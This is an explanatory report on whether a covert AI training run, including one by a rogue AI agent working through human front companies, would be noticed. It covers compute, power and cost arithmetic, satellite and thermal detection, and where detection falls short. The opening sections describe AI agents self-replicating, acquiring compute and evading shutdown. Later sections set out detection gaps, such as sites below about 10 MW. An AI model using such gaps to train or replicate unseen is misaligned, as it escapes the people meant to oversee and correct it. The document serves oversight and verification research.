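# Whether a large covert AI training run would be noticed

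## What counts as noticing a covert training run

A covert training run is the training of a large AI model by someone who conceals it from governments, the public or the owners of the machines. The largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Those chips fill a building, draw electricity, give off heat and cost a great deal of money, all of which leaves traces. Researchers who work on verifying AI agreements have mostly asked whether one government could hide such a project from the others. A newer worry concerns rogue AI agents, which act on their own outside the control of any developer or owner. The questions are whether such agents could train a new model unnoticed, using companies or people as fronts, and how large the run could get before someone noticed.

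### Pretraining and the machines it needs

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model. The model starts as a huge set of numbers, called weights, with random values. Software feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of words, the result is a general-purpose model, which developers refine in later stages.

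A run's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The usual yardstick for hardware is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, and analysts convert clusters of other chips into "H100-equivalents" to compare them. One H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Training runs often achieve 30 to 50 percent of that speed, a share called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly 800 years on a single H100, or about a month on 10,000 of them.

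Each chip commonly processes its own slice of text, and then all the chips pool their corrections to the weights before any can begin the next round. This happens many thousands of times in a run, and one slow connection delays all the chips. Builders therefore put the chips close together and join them with very fast cabling, which makes a cluster. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, with their power supply and cooling. Distributed training, in which chips at several separate sites train one model over ordinary networks, makes a single building less necessary.

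Anyone who wants a cluster can buy or rent one. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out machines in their own data centres and charge by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. They are the most familiar kind of compute owner, a term for anyone who controls the machines used for a run, including AI companies and universities. Whether a developer buys or rents largely determines who could notice the run. A buyer needs a building, which strangers can photograph, while a renter may leave little more than a customer record and some payments, neither of which outsiders can access.

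There is no agreed size above which a training run ought to be noticed. Laws and draft treaties use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties or prohibitions apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them name a threshold, and the level above which they would forbid a run ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

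### Rogue agents and their fronts

An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out long tasks as well as answer questions. The idea of such agents as independent actors owes much to *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do unaided. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Acquiring compute is central to the idea because every new copy of an agent needs a machine to run on. Shutdown gets harder as the copies spread because, as Air and colleagues point out, somebody has to disable every copy instead of containing them all at a single point. Hidden clusters would pose the same difficulty on a larger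 scale, because the authorities would have to find each one before switching it off.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has since developed tests for part of this. Its *RepliBench* splits replication into four capabilities: getting hold of the model's weights, deploying copies on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping access to the machines without coming back under human control. In the first results, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks, and on 9 of 20 when given the hardest variants. All the models failed a simulated know-your-customer check, which banks and providers use to establish who a customer is and who stands behind it, though AISI expected newer image generators to change that. AISI later reported that the best success rate on a subset of 11 evaluations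 rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025. The models were better at obtaining compute and money than at installing themselves on machines and staying there.

Those were separate tasks, most of them simplified. In May 2026 Air and colleagues reported the whole sequence. A freely downloadable model copied itself along a chain of four test machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, in under three hours and with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers had set up the target machines with known weaknesses and no other defences. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that in October the AI company Anthropic described simplified tests, with some security steps removed, in which GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish. Anthropic also warned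 that small models might be months away from copying themselves between small devices, and that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

How much this shows is disputed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it reviewed pointed in opposite directions. But the review stops at models from mid-2025, so it offers little evidence about the jump since then. The incidents of 2026 have also changed which behaviours are still hypothetical. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) treats agents breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of their own as things that have already happened, and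 full escape as still hypothetical.

Copying a model is also a far smaller job than training one. Air and colleagues' most successful downloadable model ran on a single chip, while a pretraining run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs thousands. A rogue agent might not want to train a new model anyway. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) profiles such an agent the way security analysts profile a criminal group, and notes that it could pay commercial providers for access to a finished model. It would then need neither stolen weights nor training compute, and it can currently buy that access under a pseudonym. Covert pretraining is a concern only if agents want a new model instead of more copies of an old one, so it is a narrower worry than rogue replication. It should also be a good deal easier to see.

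An AI agent cannot sign a lease or own a company in its own name. It would need a front, which is a company or person that buys, rents or signs on behalf of a hidden principal. Some fronts would know whom they served, while others might believe they worked for an ordinary employer they had never met. AISI similarly concluded from the failed identity checks that, without human enablers, the models it tested would face significant barriers to the traditional financial system. The other route is to use machines without their owner's consent, perhaps inside an AI company. METR considered this possibility in the Frontier Risk Report, which 80,000 Hours discusses in *Landmark new METR report*.

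### Four steps from seeing to acting

To say that someone "noticed" a run can mean any of four things, and different people are usually in a position to do each:

1. **Sighting.** Someone sees a facility or an account.
2. **Recognition.** Someone realises that the machines are doing large-scale training.
3. **Attribution.** Someone finds out who is behind it.
4. **Action.** Someone with authority intervenes.

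A hypothetical three-month-old company leases an empty warehouse outside a mid-sized town and installs four thousand AI chips. The planning office approves the cooling equipment, the electricity company upgrades the connection, a fire inspector walks through the building, and the local paper prints a paragraph about it. Ten weeks after turning on the machines, the company completes a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. By then dozens of people have seen the site and several hold documents about it. But none of them has had reason to ask what the chips were computing, since an animation studio or a drug-discovery start-up would have left much the same paperwork.

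The case gets no further than sighting because nothing separates this warehouse from innocent ones. Here a method's false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags, matters as much as its ability to catch the guilty one. Suppose inspectors screen 5,000 sites, one of which hosts a covert run, and their method flags 2 percent of the innocent ones. Even if it never misses a real case, they end up with about a hundred false leads and one true one. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work it takes to follow up each lead, since inspectors could feasibly phone a hundred companies but not get a search warrant for each.

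Better evidence exists, but most of it is private. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from intelligence, cybersecurity and AI safety, and concluded that open sources alone are not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most telling traces, such as a provider's internal logs, never become public. The researchers' methods are also untested on a real case of loss of control, because they knew of no confirmed one as of June 2026.

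A front company can lead investigators to attribute a training run to the wrong principal. An investigator who asks who runs the warehouse finds a registered company with a named director, and may close the case there because the details check out. Investigators usually get past a front by mapping the people around it, their messages and their loyalties. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a rogue agent has no associates to trace or question. But some laboratory built the agent and somebody deployed it, and early on investigators may be able to trace it back to them. This becomes harder as the agent acquires its own infrastructure.

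The steps don't have to happen in this order. A bank might become suspicious of the director long before anyone wonders about the chips, and a single engineer who talks could provide sighting, recognition and attribution all at once.

Action is the least studied step. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not say what response should follow or who would trigger it. Action has to come early because a training run produces a file, and closing the warehouse does not recover a file that someone has already copied elsewhere. Recognizing the run in week three leaves time to stop it, but recognizing it in week eleven allows only a warning and perhaps a prosecution. The slowness of pretraining helps the observer. Bollinger and colleagues expect that an agent could acquire in hours the resources that would take a human group weeks, but signing contracts faster does not shorten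 the ten weeks that those four thousand chips have to run.

### How a rogue agent differs from a state

Most writing on hidden AI projects is about governments. It follows the model of arms control, in which countries agree to stop or limit training and each must then check that the others have complied. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic on how difficult this is, including the point that earlier verification regimes took decades to build. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, which assumes there is a government that can agree to let them in.

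A state can also close its airspace to surveillance aircraft, forbid its utilities to share electricity records, and turn inspectors back at the border. Koopmanschap and Barten count airspace closure as a particular weakness of aerial surveillance against the actors most likely to hide something large. A rogue agent has none of these powers. Its warehouse is in a country it doesn't control, its electricity comes from an ordinary company that must obey court orders, and the police can visit. Once an authority with jurisdiction knows where to look and has grounds to act, it faces very few obstacles.

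The agent may be less likely than a state to be exposed by the people it employs. A secret state programme needs engineers, guards and officials, any of whom may defect or talk, so five of the eight proposals include protections for whistleblowers. A run managed by AI agents might employ only a handful of contractors, who know about the building but not its purpose. Smaller facilities also employ fewer people and, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, leave fewer traces. There is also no government to threaten with sanctions, so the prospect of exposure may deter the human fronts more than the agent behind them.

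A treaty would also make recognition much easier. In the kind of regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, governments declare their existing clusters when they join, and any undeclared cluster above the threshold is suspect, whatever it is computing. Without such a regime, four thousand undeclared chips in a warehouse may be legal, and an observer who finds them still has to show what they are being used for.

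## How much hardware, power and money a run needs

The figure of four thousand chips for the hypothetical warehouse comes from simple arithmetic. Anyone who knows a run's training compute can estimate how many chips it uses, how much electricity they draw and what they would cost to rent. An observer can also use a building's power supply to estimate the largest model its occupants could train in a given time.

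### The formulas

Engineers also call a model's weights its parameters, and they measure text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The first formula gives the size of the job:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵.

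Three more formulas turn that number into things an outsider might see:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

power = chips × watts per chip, including cooling and other overhead

cost = GPU-hours × hourly price

A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs roughly 3,300 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation. An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. At 40 percent of that speed, one chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days.

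A reasonable estimate of average power use is 1.2 kW per chip. The H100 itself draws up to 700 watts, but it shares a server with processors, memory and network cards, and an eight-chip server can draw about 10 kW, or 1.3 kW per chip. Cooling and other overheads multiply that by about 1.3, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), so the building needs a supply of about 1.7 kW per chip. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, which gives between 1.0 and 1.3 kW per chip. The electricity meter for a 10²⁵ run would therefore show about 4 MW, but an observer who estimated capacity from the cooling equipment would get 5 to 6 MW.

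*H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article by Narahari published by the cloud marketplace Akash, cites a median market price of $3.39 per GPU-hour. The table applies these assumptions to runs from 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP, with rounded results.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Average power | GPU-hours | Rent at $3.39 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 33 | 40 kW | 70,000 | $240,000 |
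| 10²⁴ | 330 | 0.4 MW | 700,000 | $2.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | 3,300 | 4 MW | 7 million | $24 million |
| 10²⁶ | 33,000 | 40 MW | 70 million | $240 million |
| 10²⁷ | 330,000 | 400 MW | 700 million | $2.4 billion |

Hardware, power and money all scale in proportion to the size of the run, so the percentage uncertainty is the same in every row. The 10²⁵ run would need 4,300 chips at 30 percent utilisation and 2,600 at 50 percent.

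The smallest run in the table needs four or five servers, which would fit in a back room. The chips for the 10²⁵ run use as much electricity as about 4,000 American homes, which is a lot for a warehouse but ordinary for a factory. The 10²⁶ run uses nearly as much electricity as a small city, and the 10²⁷ run needs a site that would rank among the world's largest AI data centres.

### What the chips cost

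The rent column is the least certain. Narahari's range for an H100 is about $2 to $12 per GPU-hour, so the 10²⁵ run could cost from $14 million to more than $80 million. The low prices are often for a single chip, or for capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. Neither suits a run that needs thousands of chips to work in step for three months. Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100s are a closer match. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists them at $5.97 per chip-hour, at which the same run would cost $42 million.

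Rental prices for AI chips have also risen quickly. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40 percent and that customers were scrambling for capacity. The investor Tom Tunguz found that the hourly price of a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, had risen from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks. With supply this tight, a buyer who has the money may still be unable to get the chips.

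The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which OpenAI used for its largest run of 2026. A Blackwell data-centre chip can do up to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, two and a half times as many as an H100. It draws more power than an H100 but uses less energy for the same work. Server power is 0.81 kW per H100-equivalent at OpenAI's Abilene and 0.85 kW at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, two of the largest sites in Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. That is about a third less than for H100s. Applying the same reduction to the average with overhead lowers it from 1.2 kW to about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent, or just under 2 kW per Blackwell chip.

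At the same 40 percent utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 1,300 Blackwell chips and 2.5 MW, and a run of 10²⁶ needs about 13,000 chips and 25 MW. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price for the newest group of chips, which includes the B200, at $5.45 per GPU-hour in November 2026. At that price, the smaller run costs about $15 million and the larger about $150 million, which is less than the same runs would cost on older chips, even though the newer chips cost more per hour.

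Buying the hardware takes far more money up front than renting it. Epoch AI estimates that very large sites cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Scaled down to the 1,300 Blackwell chips, the total is about $120 million, eight times the rent for 90 days. About $80 million of that is for hardware, and using an existing building might save part of the other $40 million or so. The machines would have years of use left after the run, so the buyer could train more models on them or sell the chips.

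### Longer and shorter runs

A developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. Halving the duration doubles the chips and the power, and doubling the duration halves both:

| Run | Duration | H100s | Power | Blackwell chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 days | 6,500 | 8 MW | 2,600 | 5 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 90 days | 3,300 | 4 MW | 1,300 | 2.5 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 180 days | 1,600 | 2 MW | 640 | 1.3 MW |
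| 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 days | 65,000 | 80 MW | 26,000 | 50 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 days | 33,000 | 40 MW | 13,000 | 25 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 180 days | 16,000 | 20 MW | 6,400 | 13 MW |

Using fewer GPUs for longer doesn't change the total GPU-hours, rent or electricity. The 10²⁵ FLOP run on H100s still uses about 8,400 megawatt-hours. A longer run is harder to detect at any one moment, but it gives a neighbour, an auditor or a disgruntled contractor more time to notice it.

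Developers have an incentive to keep runs fairly short because chips and training methods keep improving. Past a certain length, a developer would get a stronger model by waiting and starting later with better chips and methods. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch AI finds that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but this trade-off means that runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. A hidden developer faces the same trade-off, but might accept a weaker model if its main aim was to stay hidden.

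### DeepSeek-V3 as a test of the arithmetic

Few developers publish enough to check these formulas against a real run. The Chinese company DeepSeek did when it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and outsiders learned the details of the run from what it published. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

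DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, so each token passes through only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. The formula counts only these active parameters. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

DeepSeek's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is 35 percent of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, so its share of the hardware's theoretical maximum was lower. Someone who knew only the training compute and the duration, and assumed 40 percent utilisation, would have predicted about 1,800 chips. That is within 15 percent of the real number, which is close enough to tell a 3 MW site from a 30 MW one. DeepSeek did not report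 its power use, but at 1.2 kW per chip the cluster would have drawn about 2.5 MW.

Later training stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, this comes to $5.576 million, and at Narahari's 2026 median it would be about $9.5 million. Neither figure includes the research and trial runs that came before. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that experiments took up more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than final training runs did, and that other AI companies show the same pattern. An agent that followed a published recipe would need fewer experiments, but probably still some, because getting thousands of chips to work together is difficult even with good instructions. Each failed attempt would add time and rental costs.

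DeepSeek-V3 is the most useful benchmark for a covert run because a small training run produced a capable model. DeepSeek reported performance comparable to that of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3. A hidden run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would today fall below most of the thresholds that governments and treaty drafters have proposed.

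### The largest runs of 2026

The biggest open runs are hundreds of times larger. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, appears to have passed it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the *New York Times* used Epoch AI's estimates to put Astra at nearly 10²⁷ calculations. Parekh also gives Astra's increase over GPT-1, the first model in the series, which implies about 9 × 10²⁶.

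OpenAI's disclosures about its hardware fit that number. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell chips would take about 104 days to perform 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a normal length for a large run, and would draw nearly 200 MW. Renting them at Sarı's posted price would cost about $1.4 billion, though a company with long contracts or its own hardware pays much less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to put the most expensive runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only electricity and the share of the hardware's life that a run uses up.

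Estimates like these are rough even when nobody is hiding anything. Epoch AI can calculate training compute with the formulas if a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text, or the hardware and the duration. Otherwise it often infers training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by as much as five. It doesn't use this method for "reasoning" models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. Test scores would be even less useful for estimating the compute of a covert run, since whoever trained the model might never release it.

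A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is now small by the industry's standards. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.1 million H100s, enough for more than 300 such runs at once. An observer outside the site could not tell whether one of them was unauthorised, and would have to rely on the people and records inside.

### What improving efficiency does to a fixed limit

Detection methods usually miss training runs below a certain size, measured in megawatts, chips or dollars. Developers can train increasingly capable models without exceeding that size.

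Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that summarises Epoch AI's research, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of two to four each year. DeepSeek-V3 at least matched the original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, with less than a sixth of its roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That implies that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is within Longterm Wiki's range, though DeepSeek-V3 is only one case and an unusually efficient one.

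These figures are separate from the better-known fall in the price of using AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Much of that fall comes from smaller models and cheaper ways of running them, so using it to judge training would exaggerate how quickly training gets easier.

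The other reason is that chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's total computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, by Epoch AI's estimate, while its electricity capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 GW. Computing power per watt therefore rose by about a third each year. This result is uncertain because the power figures are heavily rounded, and because Epoch AI derived the chip numbers partly from them, using assumptions about which chips OpenAI had.

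Suppose an observer can reliably find sites above 10 MW, roughly the limit for satellite searches. With Blackwell chips, a site just under that limit can perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, twelve times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If chips and training methods keep improving at their current rates for two more years, a site with the same power could perform 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days in late 2028, and each operation would achieve as much as 4 to 16 do today.

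| | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW for 90 days, in FLOP | 4 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, in FLOP at 2026 efficiency | 4 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ |
| Largest open run, growing 5 times a year | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Largest open run, at its pace since early 2025 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

If training methods improve at the fast end of the estimates, a site that satellites might miss in 2028 could train a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, at least in pretraining. This probably overstates what a hidden developer working alone could do. Leading companies keep many of their best methods secret, and a group that knew only the published ones would lag behind the trend unless it had stolen the rest. Better methods also weaken the FLOP thresholds used in most laws, because they let developers train equally capable models with fewer FLOP. More efficient chips don't have this effect.

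The largest open runs are also growing. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (likely range four to six). At that rate, the largest open run would go from 23 times the size of the 10 MW run to more than 300 times by late 2028. Growth has been slower recently. Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, and the record only doubled in the 19 months between it and Astra. If that slower pace continued, the ratio would rise only to about 30. OpenAI's next cluster is a reason to expect faster growth. PC Gamer reports that the company plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, four times the number it used for Astra.

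A run of fixed size also becomes a smaller share of the world's computing over time. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and a 10²⁵ run would have occupied about one in 4,600 of them. A year later it would be closer to one in 15,000. False alarms then become a bigger problem, because there are more innocent clusters of the same size to rule out.

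How worrying this is depends on what a hidden model could do. If a dangerous ability, such as copying itself across well-defended networks, appears at a fixed level of capability, a 10 MW limit becomes less adequate every year, however far ahead the leading companies are. But if the danger lies in outmatching the people and systems that defend against the model, a widening gap between it and the leading models helps, because defenders can use models trained with hundreds of times more compute. Self-replication is mostly the first kind of danger, so for rogue agents the absolute level of capability deserves more weight than the gap. To keep detecting models at that level, an observer has to find smaller sites each year.

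## What satellites and aerial images show

Satellite companies sell recent photographs of almost any building on Earth, and they don't need permission from the owner, the electricity company or the country's government. Coarser images are free, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of sharper ones at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

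People who argue that nobody could hide a large AI project often point to how conspicuous its buildings are. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a possible agreement between the United States and China, reasons that most AI chips are hard to hide because they sit in data centres that are the size of small cities and use entire power plants' worth of electricity. That may well be true of most chips, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only a few thousand of them. Analysts could detect such a run from its buildings only if they could recognise much smaller sites and the developer had a site of its own.

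### How an analyst finds a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute maps large AI data centres from public evidence. Analysts collect candidate sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts before turning to overhead images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings there with those at a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

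From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, a big box with a flat roof, but analysts can recognise it by the equipment around it. Cooling units, which look like rectangular blocks with fans on top, stand beside the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. There is also normally a substation, where transformers step down the voltage of the incoming power line. A factory might have any one of these, so analysts look for the combination. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a building of the same size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

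Older images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free and show when land was cleared and building began, though at ten metres per pixel they are too coarse to show a fan. At the sites in Epoch AI's first release, getting from the start of construction to 1 GW took between 1 and 3.6 years. Construction on that scale gives observers far more notice than the training run itself would. The hypothetical company with four thousand chips would give much less notice because its warehouse was already standing, and the main change visible from above would be the new cooling equipment.

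Local permits provide some of the information missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Applications often also include blueprints and the name of the facility's owner.

The last step is to estimate the site's capacity from its cooling. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Counting the fans takes images at about 30 centimetres per pixel or better. The rest is arithmetic:

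computing power supply = number of units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

total power supply = computing power supply × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power equipment. The peak overhead accounts for the extra power the whole building needs on top of what its computers use. Epoch AI sets the peak overhead at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and at 1.4 for most others. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

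The estimates are not always that accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Its estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values that Epoch AI could find, but the analysts had tuned the model on those same values, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Their further analysis suggests that four in five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity. Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

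A twofold error in a site's estimated power hardly matters when judging whether it could train a leading model. It matters more near the limit of detection, where a 6 MW site could be estimated at anywhere from 3 to 12 MW.

Epoch AI estimates that its map covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, up from about 15 percent at its launch in November 2025. These figures don't measure the chance of catching a hidden site. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so much of the missing capacity is at sites nobody has tried to map. But the sites it has mapped were also easier to find, because companies, journalists or local officials had already mentioned most of them in public. A covert developer would not announce its site, and Epoch AI expects to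 miss obscure data centres, especially those under 100 MW.

### What images settled in Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite imagery on two known sites. One was a 100 MW data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows parts of the site without foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna had also promised to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, which the images made look unlikely well in advance.

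An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. This was the start of the region's largest data centre, but an analyst who saw the image at the time could not have told the site from the beginnings of a housing estate like the one under construction next door.

The other site was Colossus, the xAI cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines there by April 2025, though its permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Analysts also guessed the capacity of a new substation by comparing it with a similar one nearby, and their figure of about 150 MW agreed with the local utility's plans. The cooling equipment allowed only a rough estimate of 200 to 500 MW for the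 whole site, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

In both cases the analysts knew the address before they started. The Federation considers imagery poorly suited to finding data centres whose location is unknown, partly because the buildings can look generic and partly because of cost. At $15 per square kilometre, one pass over the contiguous United States would cost about $120 million, and images sharp enough to count fans would cost more. Free archives don't solve the problem, because a picture taken before the chillers were installed shows what looks like an ordinary warehouse.

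The images also did not show what the computers were doing. The policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation replies that images are still useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Both seem right, but an observer looking for a covert run needs the information about chips and power that Heim and Pilz think is missing.

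### What heat adds

Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation, so they can distinguish a building full of working machines from an idle one. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a data centre has started up. Satellites are beginning to do the same. The British company SatVu published a thermal image of a very large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 metres per pixel. The company says the image shows which parts of the campus are running and which are dormant (Lagonsin, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, 2026). SatVu launched a new satellite with similar resolution, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and it was in commercial operation by the end of June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026).

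At that resolution, a building of 2,000 square metres, large enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, would cover about 160 pixels. That might be enough to show that a warehouse is giving off far more heat than its neighbours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that a data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run continuously. Offices and most factories warm up and cool down with their working hours. But checking this would require several images of the same building each day, which SatVu describes only as a possibility for a future constellation of satellites.

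The Rockdale image also shows the method's main weakness. The heat came from machines mining bitcoin, and training a model with the same amount of electricity would have looked much the same. A thermal image can therefore disprove a company's claim that its building is empty, but not a claim that the building is a bitcoin mine.

### How small a site satellites can find

The 10 MW limit often cited on this subject comes largely from one classifier, a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to sort satellite images into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the two smallest was a university cluster.

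This is thin evidence for such an important limit. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained. If there were ten and the program found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If there were thirty, it could be as high as about 10 percent. They also give no false-alarm rate. Even if the program wrongly flagged only one building in a thousand, it would produce a thousand false leads for every million buildings examined.

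The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that gap. A site for a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall within it, since it needs a supply of roughly 4 to 6 MW, depending on the chips. Clymer's test therefore gives no direct evidence on whether a satellite search would find such a site.

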